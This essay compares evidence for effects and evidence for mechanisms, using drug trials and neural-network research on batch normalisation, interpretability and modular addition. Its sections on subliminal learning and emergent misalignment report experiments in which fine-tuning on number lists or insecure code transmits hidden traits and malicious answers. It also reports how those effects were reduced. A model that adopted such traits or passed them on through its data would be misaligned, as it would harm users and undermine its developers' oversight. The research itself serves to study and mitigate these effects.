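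Ten patients without a comparison group are weak evidence, because periods of mania often end by themselves. In 1970 Danish psychiatrists published a much better test with 84 women who were already taking lithium. They kept 45 on the drug and secretly switched the other 39 to a placebo. Within five months 21 of the women on placebo had relapsed, and none on lithium had. If lithium made no difference, the chance that all 21 relapses would fall in the placebo group is about 2 in a billion. But stopping lithium suddenly can cause a relapse, so the trial probably exaggerated how well the drug prevents relapses. Later trials have found a smaller but still clear benefit over placebo.

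Researchers have not settled how lithium stabilises mood. They know that it inhibits several enzymes, including inositol monophosphatase and GSK-3, which both help to pass signals inside cells, but they don't know which of these effects, if any, helps patients. This is little reason to doubt the trials showing that lithium works, because researchers were unlikely to have found the mechanism by now. Nobody understands very well how the brain produces mania, and no animal has an illness that closely matches bipolar disorder.

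### Drugs that worked as intended and killed patients

With encainide and flecainide, doctors had the opposite problem. They knew what these drugs do to the heart, but were wrong about what they do to patients. People who have had a heart attack often have premature heartbeats, and those who have many are more likely to die suddenly. Both drugs suppress premature beats by blocking the channels through which sodium enters heart cells. Many doctors therefore prescribed them, on roughly this reasoning:

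1. Premature beats after a heart attack can set off a fatal disturbance of the heart's rhythm.
2. The drugs suppress premature beats.
3. So the drugs prevent deaths.

The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial began in 1987 to test this. The investigators first gave patients a drug and checked whether it suppressed their premature beats. For the main comparison, they took only the patients in whom it did and randomly assigned them to continue the drug or receive a placebo. The second premise was therefore true of these patients.

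After an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients on encainide or flecainide had died (8.3 per cent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 per cent). That is about one extra death for every 21 patients treated. Rhythm disturbances, which the drugs were supposed to prevent, accounted for 43 deaths in the drug group and 16 in the placebo group. The investigators stopped giving both drugs in April 1989, when the danger became clear.

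Cardiologists now think the drugs' main action, blocking sodium channels, also caused the harm. Blocking these channels slows the electrical signal that makes the heart contract. In a scarred heart, a slowed signal can travel around the damaged area and return to tissue that is ready to fire again, so it keeps circling. The same drug can therefore prevent the premature beats that start some rhythm disturbances and make other disturbances more likely.

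Wilde (2021), in *Mechanistic reasoning and the problem of masking*, distinguishes a component effect, which a cause has through one mechanism, from a net effect, which it has through all of them together. Exercise burns calories, for example, but it can also increase appetite, so we can't tell from the calories alone whether a person who exercises more will lose weight. In the heart trial, the net effect was an increase of 4.8 percentage points in deaths. If suppressing premature beats had saved one patient in every hundred, the drugs must have killed nearly six in every hundred in other ways.

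Parkkinen and colleagues don't accept that this case discredits evidence of mechanisms, because they argue that doctors had little reason to think that fewer premature beats would mean fewer deaths. This is a fair criticism of the first premise, since premature beats might predict death mainly because badly damaged hearts produce both. In that case, suppressing the beats would do little to prevent deaths. But doctors did understand how the drugs acted on the beats, and it was easy to mistake this for understanding how the drugs would affect survival.

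Howick has proposed two conditions under which mechanisms can support a treatment without a trial of its final outcome. There should be no obvious gaps in what we know about the steps from treatment to benefit, and we should take into account how complicated and unpredictable those steps are. Wilde thinks these conditions are not enough and gives hormone replacement therapy as a counterexample. Researchers had extensive evidence that it lowers blood fats, and observational studies had suggested that it protects women's hearts, but a large randomised trial in 2002 suggested that it does not. The result surprised researchers because the gaps in their knowledge were not obvious. If Howick also ruled out hidden gaps, almost no treatment would qualify, and nobody could tell which ones did.

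Knowledge of a mechanism is more useful when doctors have also observed the outcome they care about. Some newborn babies have lungs too immature to supply their blood with oxygen, and a machine can add the oxygen outside the body. According to Williamson, early observational studies suggested that this raised survival from about 20 per cent to about 80 per cent, and doctors knew in detail how the machine worked. He agrees with the philosopher John Worrall that this evidence was already sufficient. Researchers still ran at least five randomised trials, and babies in the comparison groups died. Doctors had already seen many more babies survive with the machine, so they didn't have to infer the benefit from how it worked.

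## Effects in neural networks that were established before they were explained

Researchers can test whether a change to a neural network makes a difference by training the network twice, from the same starting weights and on the same data, and changing only that one thing. This is faster than a medical trial and better controlled, since no two patients are alike. Few experiments in any field come closer to an intervention in Woodward's sense. Researchers can therefore establish an effect in a neural network long before they can explain it, and sometimes while most of them believe a wrong explanation.

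### Batch normalisation

A neural network passes numbers through a series of layers. Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, added a small calculation between the layers. For each number x that a unit receives, the calculation finds its mean μ and standard deviation σ over the current batch of training examples. It then replaces x with

y = γ(x − μ)/σ + β

The normalisation gives the numbers an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Training also adjusts γ and β, so the network can undo the normalisation if that reduces its errors. With this addition, one of the best image classifiers of the time reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps, partly because each step could be larger without training going wrong.

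Ioffe and Szegedy explained this as the result of reducing what they called internal covariate shift. As training changes the early layers, the inputs to the later layers change too, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Normalising those inputs should make them more stable and so speed up training. Most researchers accepted this explanation, although there was little direct evidence for it.

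In *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018), Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested Ioffe and Szegedy's explanation that batch normalisation helps training by keeping the distribution of each layer's inputs stable. After each normalisation, they added random noise whose average and spread changed at every training step. This made the inputs less stable than in a network with no normalisation, so on Ioffe and Szegedy's account the network should have trained badly. It trained almost as well as the ordinary normalised network and much better than the unnormalised one. The same amount of noise stopped an unnormalised network from training at all, so the noise was strong enough to matter.

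The old explanation could still hold if averages and spreads are the wrong way to measure the shift, so Santurkar and colleagues also measured how much the best adjustment to a layer's weights changes once the earlier layers have been updated. On this measure, the normalised networks often had more shift than the others.

Batch normalisation, like continental drift, was a real effect with a refuted mechanism, but anyone who doubted the effect could check it by training two networks, one with it and one without. Nobody concluded from the refutation that batch normalisation doesn't work.

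Santurkar and colleagues proposed that normalisation makes the landscape of training smoother. Training is like walking downhill in fog, where height is the network's error and the walker can feel only the slope underfoot. On rough ground the slope can change completely after one long stride, so only short steps are safe. The researchers found that the slope changed far less along each step in normalised networks, by a factor of almost 100 early in training. They also tried other kinds of normalisation that made the inputs less stable than they were without any. These smoothed the landscape and sped up training about as well as the original kind, as we would expect if smoothness is what matters.

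This is probably the best-known explanation now, but there are competing ones. *Exponential convergence rates for Batch Normalization* (2018) suggests that normalisation helps at least partly because it lets training adjust the length and direction of a set of weights separately. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes an account of networks with shortcuts around their layers. In this account, normalisation makes the signal mostly take the shortcuts at first, so a deep network initially behaves like a shallow one.

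*Spectral Flattening Is All Muon Needs* (2026) still says that a formal explanation of why normalisation allows larger training steps "has remained elusive". It proposes that the largest safe step for a layer is proportional to 1/λ, where λ measures how strongly the layer's inputs are concentrated in a single direction. In a small image classifier, λ grew to around 1,000 in the later layers without normalisation but stayed small with it. This may be a more exact version of the smoothing account, since concentrated inputs also tend to make the landscape curve sharply in one direction.

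### Subliminal learning

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues reported that a language model can pick up another model's preferences from data that have nothing to do with them. They called this subliminal learning in work that *Nature* published in 2026. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (Hu, Koyejo and Potts, 2026) describes the usual experiment. Researchers instruct a model, the "teacher", to love owls, and ask it to continue lists of numbers. They throw away any answer that isn't properly formatted. They then fine-tune a "student" on the rest, which means training an already trained model further on a smaller set of data. The student is usually a copy of the model the teacher came from, and it never sees the instruction about owls. But when researchers ask for its favourite animal, it says "owl" much more often than it did before.

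To check whether fine-tuning on any list of numbers disturbs a model's answers, researchers train another student on numbers that the same model wrote without the instruction. *Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reports strong transfer in Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B and rules out the fine-tuning procedure as the source of the preference.

The transfer works mainly when the teacher and student start from the same model, as Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*. This makes it less likely that the numbers refer to owls in some way that the filter missed, since other models should be able to pick up such a reference too. However, Hu and colleagues mention recent work in which a trait passed between different models when the teacher answered a broad range of questions, and ordinary meaning may play a larger part in that case.

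A list of numbers can contain information about owls. *Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) proves that the teacher's numbers contain such information whenever the instruction changes the probabilities of its answers at all. On average, the numbers are then more probable given the instruction than without it. If the instruction raised the chance of a 7 at certain places from 10 to 11 per cent, nobody reading the lists would notice. But the numbers at 10,000 such places would typically be about 220 times as probable if the model had been told to love owls as if it hadn't. Hu and colleagues worked backwards from the numbers to the instruction by searching for the text that best predicted them, and the text they found named the right animal in 18 of 20 attempts. The objection that numbers can't contain information about owls would exclude every mechanism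 if it were true, but it fails for much the same reason as the one about silent bats, because it assumes that a signal people can't detect isn't there.

This still doesn't explain why a student that learns to imitate the numbers should start to name owls. Cloud and colleagues proved a theorem that covers part of the answer. A simple version of it goes as follows:

1. A teacher and a student begin with the same weights, and training then changes the teacher's weights by a small amount d.
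2. The teacher's outputs on any given inputs therefore change by roughly Jd, where J records how much each output depends on each weight.
3. The student takes one small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's. If we measure its error by squared differences, this step changes its weights by ηJᵀJd, where η sets the size of the step.
4. To see whether the student has moved in the teacher's direction, we multiply this change by d, which gives η|Jd|².

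A square can't be negative, so the student never moves away from the teacher's direction, and the student moves towards it unless the teacher's outputs on those inputs are unchanged. This holds whatever the inputs are about, so if the teacher's small change came from learning a trait, the student's step also takes it towards that trait. The argument doesn't work for a student with different starting weights, because its J is different.

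*Quantum Subliminal Learning* (2026) points out that the theorem covers only a first step near the shared starting point, whereas real training takes many steps. In the usual owl experiment, the researchers instruct the teacher without changing its weights, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply.

*Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting* (Kitkana and Arora, 2026) studied longer training in a much simpler network, with ten outputs for recognising handwritten digits and three spare outputs that had no assigned meaning. The teacher learned to recognise digits using only the first ten outputs. The student began with the same initial weights and learned only to match the teacher's three spare outputs on images of random noise. Although its training included no digits, the student recognised an average of 55 per cent of them correctly over 100 runs, where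 guessing would give 10 per cent. The worst run reached 26 per cent.

Kitkana and Arora then tested the supposed mechanism by removing any part of a training step that would have made the student better at recognising digits. The student learned to match the spare outputs as well as before, but its accuracy on digits fell to 10 per cent. The part they removed was tiny. On average, the direction of a step was almost unrelated to the direction that would improve digit recognition, but steps tended slightly towards it, and the effect added up over many steps.

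The best case for doubt comes from *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (Nief, Fu and colleagues, 2026). LoRA fine-tunes a model with less computation by leaving its original weights alone and training a small adjustment to them, whose "rank" limits how complicated it can be. Before fine-tuning, Qwen named wolves 8.9 per cent of the time when asked about animals. A student model trained on numbers generated by a teacher model that favoured wolves named them 20.8 per cent of the time at rank 8 and 50.4 per cent at rank 32, but only 10.3 per cent at rank 512. When Nief and colleagues trained all the weights, the effect disappeared. It also mostly disappeared when they removed Qwen's standard opening instruction before asking about animals, with the rank 32 figure falling from 50.4 to 12.9 per cent.

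Nief and colleagues show that the student does acquire the preference, but only under particular conditions, so the effect is not an artifact in the sense of something that only looks real because of how it is measured. The conditions may differ between kinds of network. Kitkana and Arora's digit network didn't use LoRA. Hu and colleagues produced the effect in models that had shown no sign of it, for example by training only the part of the student that turns words into numbers. The most consistent results in the original work came from OpenAI's models, whose fine-tuning method is not public. A careful claim that the effect operates would therefore mention the shared starting model, the training method and the context of the question.

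One proposed explanation of subliminal learning has already failed. The idea was that some numbers are "entangled" with some animals, so that training a model to write 087, say, also makes it more likely to write "owl". Blank and colleagues report that the effect survived when other researchers removed the entangled numbers from the training data. They propose instead that the instruction that gives the teacher its preference shifts the teacher's internal activity in much the same way whatever the question, and that the student learns a similar shift. When they cancelled this shift in the teacher, its numbers no longer passed on the preference. Cancelling the corresponding shift in the student removed only a little over half of the effect, so this explanation is probably incomplete. Liu and colleagues tested a related idea with a malicious teacher. After ordinary training on its numbers,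 29.55 per cent of the student's answers were misaligned, meaning malicious or otherwise contrary to what its makers want. When they limited how far training could move the student in the direction associated with the trait, the figure fell to 6.45 per cent.

### Emergent misalignment

Also in 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models to write code with security flaws. The models then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect the researchers called emergent misalignment. This was surprising because most people expected narrow training to have narrow effects. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) remarks that a narrow change "would need no explanation".

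Betley and colleagues had a control that addressed a reasonable doubt, that the broad misalignment was just another example of fine-tuning wearing away a model's safety training. Researchers already knew that this happens and that it makes a model refuse fewer harmful requests. In the control, a model was fine-tuned on nearly the same flawed code, but the requests presented it as material for a computer security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared, so neither fine-tuning nor flawed code was enough to produce it. The deciding factor was apparently what the examples implied about the intentions of whoever wrote the code.

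*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) reports that the effect has since appeared across model families, sizes and fine-tuning methods, including LoRA at rank 1, the lowest rank possible. This weakens another reasonable doubt, that the effect might be peculiar to a few models, and makes it much more robust than subliminal learning appears to be. Its size is harder to establish. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) describes it as broad but uneven across questions, so a figure for how often a model is misaligned depends heavily on the questions asked. The claim that such training makes malicious answers to unrelated questions more common is better supported than any particular percentage.

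A language model learns from text by many kinds of people and can imitate many kinds of character. A malicious character would write flawed code for someone who didn't ask for it. One proposed mechanism is that training may more easily make the model imitate such a character in general than change only how it writes code. This would also explain the security course result, because a helpful teacher would write the same code there.

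*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* identifies a pattern of internal activity that is present before fine-tuning and that four unrelated kinds of bad training data have in common. Removing this pattern throughout fine-tuning cut broad misalignment from 27.7 per cent to zero. Adding it to a model that had not been fine-tuned produced misaligned answers up to 45.4 per cent of the time.

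*Not All Misalignment Is Alike* says that, despite these impressive results, researchers still disagree about why such narrow data have such broad effects. Liu and colleagues also mention an earlier attempt to block the internal features responsible. It worked at first, but the misalignment later returned, possibly by another route.

In early 2025, it was reasonable to start with a low probability for emergent misalignment, and a few months later for subliminal learning. The lack of a known mechanism added little reason for doubt. Hardly anyone had looked for one, so there was almost no chance that it would have been found even if the effects were real. Other explanations for the results were better grounds for doubt, and researchers could test those by training another model.

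### Alchemy and engineering

Machine learning researchers have argued about how much this lack of understanding matters. In December 2017 Ali Rahimi of Google gave a talk at NIPS, one of the field's main conferences, where he and Benjamin Recht had won an award for a paper from ten years earlier. Synced (2017) reports him as saying that "machine learning has become alchemy", though he added that alchemy had worked and had helped to invent many things. He thought such methods were good enough for sharing photographs but not for systems that people rely on in medicine. One of his examples was batch normalisation, which everyone used although nobody had properly tested the standard explanation of why it worked.

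Yann LeCun, then at Facebook, called the comparison insulting and, more importantly, wrong. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he argued that useful inventions have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the steam engine came before thermodynamics. According to Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018), he compared researchers who use only methods they understand to someone who looks for lost keys under a streetlight because the light is there.

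Rahimi and LeCun disagreed less than their exchange suggests. LeCun agreed that understanding is good, and Rahimi never denied that the methods work. *An Addendum to Alchemy* (2017), which Rahimi wrote with Recht, says that they used "alchemy" to name a method that produces practical results, not as an insult. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi added that he wanted "simple experiments and simple theorems" that would help people, especially newcomers, see why a method works, and that the problem wasn't a lack of theory.

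Batch normalisation supports both LeCun and Rahimi. If engineers had refused to use it until someone could explain it, they would have given up years of faster training for nothing, as LeCun would have predicted. But researchers also spent three years repeating an explanation that a fairly simple experiment could have tested, which was Rahimi's complaint. Understanding why a method works also helps people judge when it will stop working, which matters more in a hospital than in a photo library.

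However, the famous inventions in LeCun's history are a biased sample, like the cases of Spallanzani and Wegener, so they can't show how often unexplained methods turn out well. Alchemists discovered real chemical processes without understanding them, but they were just as confident that they could make gold. The reason to trust batch normalisation is that networks train faster with it than without it, and that reason would hold even if no other invention had come before the theory explaining it.

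In 2026 a group of 14 researchers argued that the theory is now on its way. Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, admit that people still train networks mostly by trial and error and that theory has little influence on daily practice. But they think that a "learning mechanics" is emerging, which would describe how training moves a network's weights much as physics describes how forces move objects. Their evidence comes from five kinds of research:

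- simplified networks whose learning mathematicians can work out exactly;
- limiting cases, such as networks with infinitely wide layers, that are easier to analyse than real ones;
- simple empirical laws, such as those that relate a network's error to its size and the amount of data;
- methods for separating the effects of training settings, such as the size of each step, from the rest of the process;
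- patterns that recur across very different networks and tasks.

Simon and colleagues also argue that deep learning is unusually easy to study, because researchers know the equations that govern training and can record every weight at every step. Simon and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is complexity. This is a good reason to expect progress, though we can't tell from it how long that will take.

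Even a successful theory of this kind might not explain why training on one set of numbers makes a model prefer owls. Simon and colleagues expect it to predict broad averages, as a theory of gases predicts pressure without following each molecule. They leave the inner workings of particular networks largely to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to identify the computations inside a trained network, and they compare the two fields to physics and biology. But better theory would gradually raise the chance of discovering a real effect's mechanism. If researchers could routinely explain what fine-tuning does to a model, an effect that remained unexplained after years of work would deserve more suspicion than subliminal learning did in 2025.

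## Reported mechanisms inside neural networks and how they are tested

Anyone can find out whether a neural network adds correctly by giving it some sums. It is harder to find out how it adds, because many different procedures give the same answers. "This network adds by rotating points around a circle" is a mechanism claim, and the network's correct answers do little to support it. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for better support by recording the numbers inside the network and changing some of them. (Language models can also describe how they reached an answer, but someone would have to check those descriptions in the same way.)

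Since researchers can read and change every number in a network, their mistakes tend to come from what they infer from the measurements.

### From decoding to mechanism

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, separate several claims that are easy to run together. Suppose a researcher thinks that one part of an adding network holds the first of the two numbers. She might mean any of these:

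1. An observer can work out the first number from the activity of that part.
2. The rest of the network uses this information.
3. Changing the part changes the answer.
4. The part does the particular job she attributes to it.
5. This part and the others, connected as she describes, produce the network's answers.

Evidence for one of these claims may not establish the next. Even if the third claim is true, the second may be false, because the part may hold other information that the network needs.

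Researchers usually test the first claim by probing. An activation is the number that a unit produces for a given input, and a probe is a small classifier trained to predict some property, such as whether a word is a noun, from a set of activations. If the probe succeeds on new examples, the activations contain information about that property. But a powerful probe may itself do much of the computation needed to identify the property, and the network may not use the information. Hu and colleagues cite studies in which language models encoded grammatical properties that their task didn't require, and in which a probe's accuracy was a poor guide to how much the information mattered.

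Researchers have to intervene to find out whether the network uses the information. In ablation, they switch a component off, often by setting its activations to zero or to their average, and see whether the answers get worse. They can also remove only the information a probe found and leave the rest of the activity unchanged.

Ablation can make a component look less important than it is, because other parts may compensate. When researchers remove attention heads, the components that move information between words, from a language model, later components partly make up for the loss, to a degree that varies between inputs. Ablation can also make a component look more important than it is. Hu and colleagues give the example of zebra finches, in which temporarily silencing one brain region disrupts singing at once, but permanently damaging the same region causes only a passing problem. The sudden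 silencing apparently disrupts other regions that the bird needs for singing. In Woodward's terms, the intervention affects the song by some other route.

Activation patching is usually less disruptive than ablation. Researchers run the network on two inputs and copy a component's activations from one run into the other. Suppose the network is computing 5 + 4, and they copy in the component's activations from 2 + 4. If the component supplies the first number, the answer should change from 9 to 6. That change would be better evidence of the component's role than an ablation result, because the hypothesis predicts a specific wrong answer. The result can still depend on which second input the researchers choose and how they measure the effect. Patching also can't distinguish between some explanations, such as whether the component stores the first number or merely passes it on, since both would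 give 6.

All these methods need a candidate component, and single units are often poor candidates. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe units that respond to several unrelated things, probably because a network has more things to represent than it has units. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that tries to break the mixture up. It rewrites a list of activations x as

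x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

where each d is a fixed direction, meaning a pattern across many units, and each f measures how strongly that pattern is present. Training rewards the autoencoder for reproducing x accurately while keeping most of the f's at zero. Researchers then look at the texts for which a particular f is large and give the feature a name, such as "the Golden Gate Bridge".

A named feature is evidence for the first claim on the list, but researchers have to intervene on the feature to learn whether the network uses it. The features also depend on the autoencoder. A larger autoencoder often splits a feature into several finer ones, and two autoencoders trained separately on the same network can find different features.

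The last claim is about how faithful the whole account is, meaning how closely it matches the computation that produced the output. A demanding test is to replace parts of the network with the calculation the account describes and check whether the answers stay the same.

### Adding on a circle

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) made an early and unusually complete attempt at all five steps in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a small transformer, the kind of network used in language models, to add two numbers from 0 to 112 and give the remainder after division by 113. This is modular addition, which works like a clock with 113 hours. They trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got those right but failed on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, it started to get nearly all the others right too.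 Researchers call this delayed success grokking.

The procedure that Nanda and colleagues found is easiest to follow on a clock face, where each hour is 30° and 10 + 3 = 1.

1. Turn each number into an angle and take its cosine and sine. For 10 the angle is 300°, which gives (0.5, −0.866). For 3 it is 90°, which gives (0, 1).
2. Find the cosine and sine of the two angles added together, using identities from school trigonometry:
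 - cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B = 0.5 × 0 − (−0.866) × 1 = 0.866
 - sin(A + B) = sin A cos B + cos A sin B = −0.866 × 0 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.5
3. Give each possible answer C the score cos(A + B) cos C + sin(A + B) sin C, which equals cos(A + B − C). The answer 1, at 30°, scores 0.75 + 0.25 = 1. The answer 2 scores 0.866, and the answer 7, on the opposite side of the clock, scores −1.
4. Choose the answer with the highest score, which is 1.

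With 113 hours, a single circle leaves very little room for error. The network used five circles. Adding one to a number moves its point by 14/113 of a turn on the first circle, and by 35/113, 41/113, 42/113 and 52/113 on the others. On the first circle, an answer that is 8 too high scores 0.998, while the right answer scores 1. But the wrong answer does badly on two of the other circles. If all five count equally, its total is about 1.4, compared with 5 for the right answer.

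Nanda and colleagues had several kinds of evidence. The numbers that the network assigned to its inputs contained strong waves at six frequencies, each corresponding to one of these circles, but later parts of the network made significant use of only five. Decoding therefore isn't enough, since anyone looking only at those numbers would have counted the sixth frequency as part of the mechanism.

They then found ten directions in the activity of the hidden units, one for the cosine and one for the sine at each of the five frequencies. A single term, the cosine or sine of the combined angle, accounted for 93 to 98 per cent of the variation in activity along each direction. This is much more specific than finding periodic activity. As *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) points out, a network that adds this way has to multiply something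 from the first number by something from the second, so periodic activity alone doesn't show that it is adding.

Ablation gave the expected results. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the network's scores made its error much larger, while removing everything except those five reduced the error by 70 per cent. Removing the ten directions made the network do worse than random guessing.

Finally, they replaced 433 of the 512 hidden units with formulas made of sines and cosines. The error rose by only 3 per cent and accuracy didn't change. The network produces about 1.4 million final scores, one for each combination of two inputs and a possible answer, and a weighted sum of five cosines explained 95 per cent of the variation in them.

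Nanda and colleagues also used the account to study training. The circles began to form after about 1,400 passes through the data, thousands of passes before the network's answers to new sums suddenly improved. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes a related explanation of grokking, in which a memorising procedure competes with a general one. Proponents of this explanation predicted, and then confirmed, that a network could also lose its general ability after further training on too little data. That is good evidence for the competition, though it doesn't depend on the general procedure being trigonometric.

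### Two algorithms, or one

Later in 2023, Zhong, Liu and colleagues reported in *The Clock and the Pizza* that some networks add differently. They called Nanda's procedure the Clock and the new one the Pizza. In the Pizza, the network places the two numbers on a circle as before, then takes the point halfway between them. For 10 and 3 on an ordinary clock, this point is (0.25, 0.067), at an angle of 15°. Doubling that angle gives 30°, the position of 1. The network can do this approximately with sums and absolute values, so it doesn't have to multiply the two inputs.

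The Pizza has a weakness that the Clock doesn't, because its score for the right answer is proportional to the distance from the centre to the point halfway between the two numbers. The numbers 6 and 7 also make 1 on a clock, but their halfway point is 0.97 of the way from the centre to the edge, while the one for 10 and 3 is only 0.26 of the way. The Pizza's score for the right answer should therefore be almost four times as high for 6 + 7 as for 10 + 3, whereas in the Clock the two scores should be equal. If the numbers are exactly opposite, such as 1 and 7, the halfway point is the centre and has no direction, which is partly why a Pizza network needs more than one circle.

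Zhong and colleagues tested these predictions on two networks that added numbers modulo 59. One was a standard transformer, whose attention can weigh inputs differently. In the other, they fixed the attention to weigh all inputs equally. The second network's scores depended on the difference between the two numbers, as the Pizza predicts, and the first network's did not. When the researchers isolated single circles in the second network, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in its scores, and the Clock formula about 75 per cent.

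A researcher who had tested only the Clock formula could easily have taken 75 per cent as confirmation. Comparison with a rival formula revealed the mistake.

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues later argued, in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), that the Clock and the Pizza are two versions of one procedure. It resembles the Chinese remainder theorem, which identifies a number from its remainders. For example, the only whole number from 0 to 90 that leaves 3 when divided by 7 and 10 when divided by 13 is 10. In the network, each circle narrows the answer to a group of candidates, and the network picks the one that fits all the groups. If this account is right, the number of circles should grow only with the logarithm of the modulus, and McCracken and colleagues found that it did in their networks.

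Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and say that the Clock doesn't occur naturally. They compared hundreds of trained networks and re-examined two that Zhong and colleagues had published. In both, including the supposed Clock, the activity in the first hidden layer formed the disc of halfway points associated with the Pizza. But by their own statistics, the two kinds of network differ very strongly on one of Zhong's measures, which compares how small changes to each input affect the scores. Sager, Aceituno and colleagues (2026), in *Grokking Can Be Steered*, still treat the procedures as distinct. They report that all their networks that grokked used the trigonometric procedure and none used the Pizza.

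The claim that these networks represent numbers as points on circles has held up well, but the claim about how they combine the points is in dispute. Whether two networks use "the same algorithm" depends on how much detail the description includes. Sager and colleagues found the same procedure spread over the equivalent of about 154 of 256 units in some networks and 254 in others. An account that names particular units is therefore much less likely to apply to another network than one that describes only the procedure.

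Researchers are also still working out why these circles appear. *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) traces a network's final frequencies to its random starting weights. *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition* (Memana, 2026) shows that a single unit trained on the task need not settle on one frequency, so the task alone cannot explain why the circles appear.

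### Several explanations that pass the same tests

Zhong and colleagues could compare two algorithms because they had thought of both. In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues set out to count all the explanations that would pass the usual tests. They used very small networks trained on logical functions such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. In one network, they found 85 circuits (subsets of its units and connections) that gave the right answer every time. On average, each circuit could be interpreted as a series of logical steps in more than 500 ways.

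Even this simple function can be computed through different steps. A network might work out whether at least one input is true, work out whether both are, and combine the results, or it might check for "first but not second" and for "second but not first". Méloux and colleagues also worked in the other direction, starting with candidate algorithms and using interventions to look for each one inside the network. Several algorithms passed this test, and a single algorithm could match different parts of the same network.

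Finding one circuit that works is therefore weak evidence that it is the right one. If exactly one of the 85 circuits that passed the test were right, and all were equally plausible beforehand, each would have about a 1.2 per cent chance of being right. A researcher who stops at the first success is in much the same position as the physiologists who thought in 1847 that ether dissolved brain fat.

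*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) offers a possible reply to the worry that a network can be decomposed in more than one way. It rejects the assumption that only one decomposition is the true one. Biologists choose whether to study organs, cells or molecules according to their purpose, without asking which level is the real one. On this view, researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand, predict and control the network.

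This works when the explanations are compatible. An account of a network in terms of circles and one in terms of single units can both be true. But an account on which the network computes whether both inputs are true and one on which it never does can't both be right, whatever the researcher's purpose. Someone who only wants to predict the network's answers may not care which is right, as long as both accounts give the same predictions for every input she will use.

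Another reply is that "exclusive or" is too easy, because its four possible inputs provide very little evidence to separate the explanations. The adding networks had thousands of inputs, and the Clock and the Pizza predicted different scores for many of them. That is a fair point, but bigger networks also contain vastly more circuits, and nobody can list them all, so it isn't clear whether the problem shrinks or grows with network size. In either case, the remedy is to look for an experiment where the remaining explanations predict different results.

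### Features in networks that have learned nothing

Also in 2025, Thomas Heap and colleagues asked whether sparse autoencoders would find meaningful features in networks that had learned nothing. They trained autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, and on copies whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. A language model then described each feature based on texts that activated it, and they scored each description by how well it predicted which other texts would activate the feature. Features from the random copies scored about as well as features from the trained models.

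A random network scrambles its input, but the same word still produces similar activations each time. An autoencoder can pick out those activations as a feature, and "responds to the word *bank*" is then an accurate description of it. The structure comes from the text and survives the scrambling.

The result matters because researchers might have taken a passing score as evidence that a feature reflects something learned. Suppose, using invented figures, that 80 per cent of features pass in a trained model and 75 per cent pass in a random one. A pass then multiplies the odds that a feature reflects something learned by 80/75, or about 1.07, so it provides almost no evidence. In the formula for missing explanations, f is nearly as large as d in this case.

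Defenders of autoencoders can answer that the scores are flawed, not the features. Heap and colleagues noticed that features from random networks tended to be simpler and were often tied to single words, a difference the scores didn't capture. Researchers can also intervene on a pattern, as they did with the one linked to emergent misalignment, which gives them evidence about the model that no description of a feature could. Both replies seem right, but both imply that a convincing label is not enough. An easy precaution would be to run the same analysis on an untrained copy of the model and report both results.

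### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Interventions have a problem of their own if researchers have too much freedom in interpreting them. To test whether a network follows an algorithm, researchers map the network's activations to the algorithm's variables. They change a variable, use the map to make the corresponding change in the network, and check whether the network's output changes to match the algorithm's. If it always does, they conclude that the network implements the algorithm.

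Denis Sutter and colleagues proved in 2025 that if the map can be as complicated as we like, any network matches any algorithm on this test, under fairly mild assumptions such as that different inputs produce different activations. They also tried the test on language models with random weights, using the task of completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". A random model can't do this task, yet with a flexible enough map it matched the algorithm for it 100 per cent of the time.

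The match comes from the map, which can pick out whatever internal setting makes the network produce the answer the algorithm requires, much as someone free to choose the code book can decode any message into any text of the same length. The philosopher Hilary Putnam raised a similar problem about computation in 1988, arguing that, on a loose enough definition, every ordinary physical object runs every finite program. A common reply was that to run a program, an object must also be such that it would have behaved correctly in situations that didn't arise. Sutter's result shows that even this requirement may be too weak, since the researchers did test what would happen under interventions, but the map determined what each intervention was.

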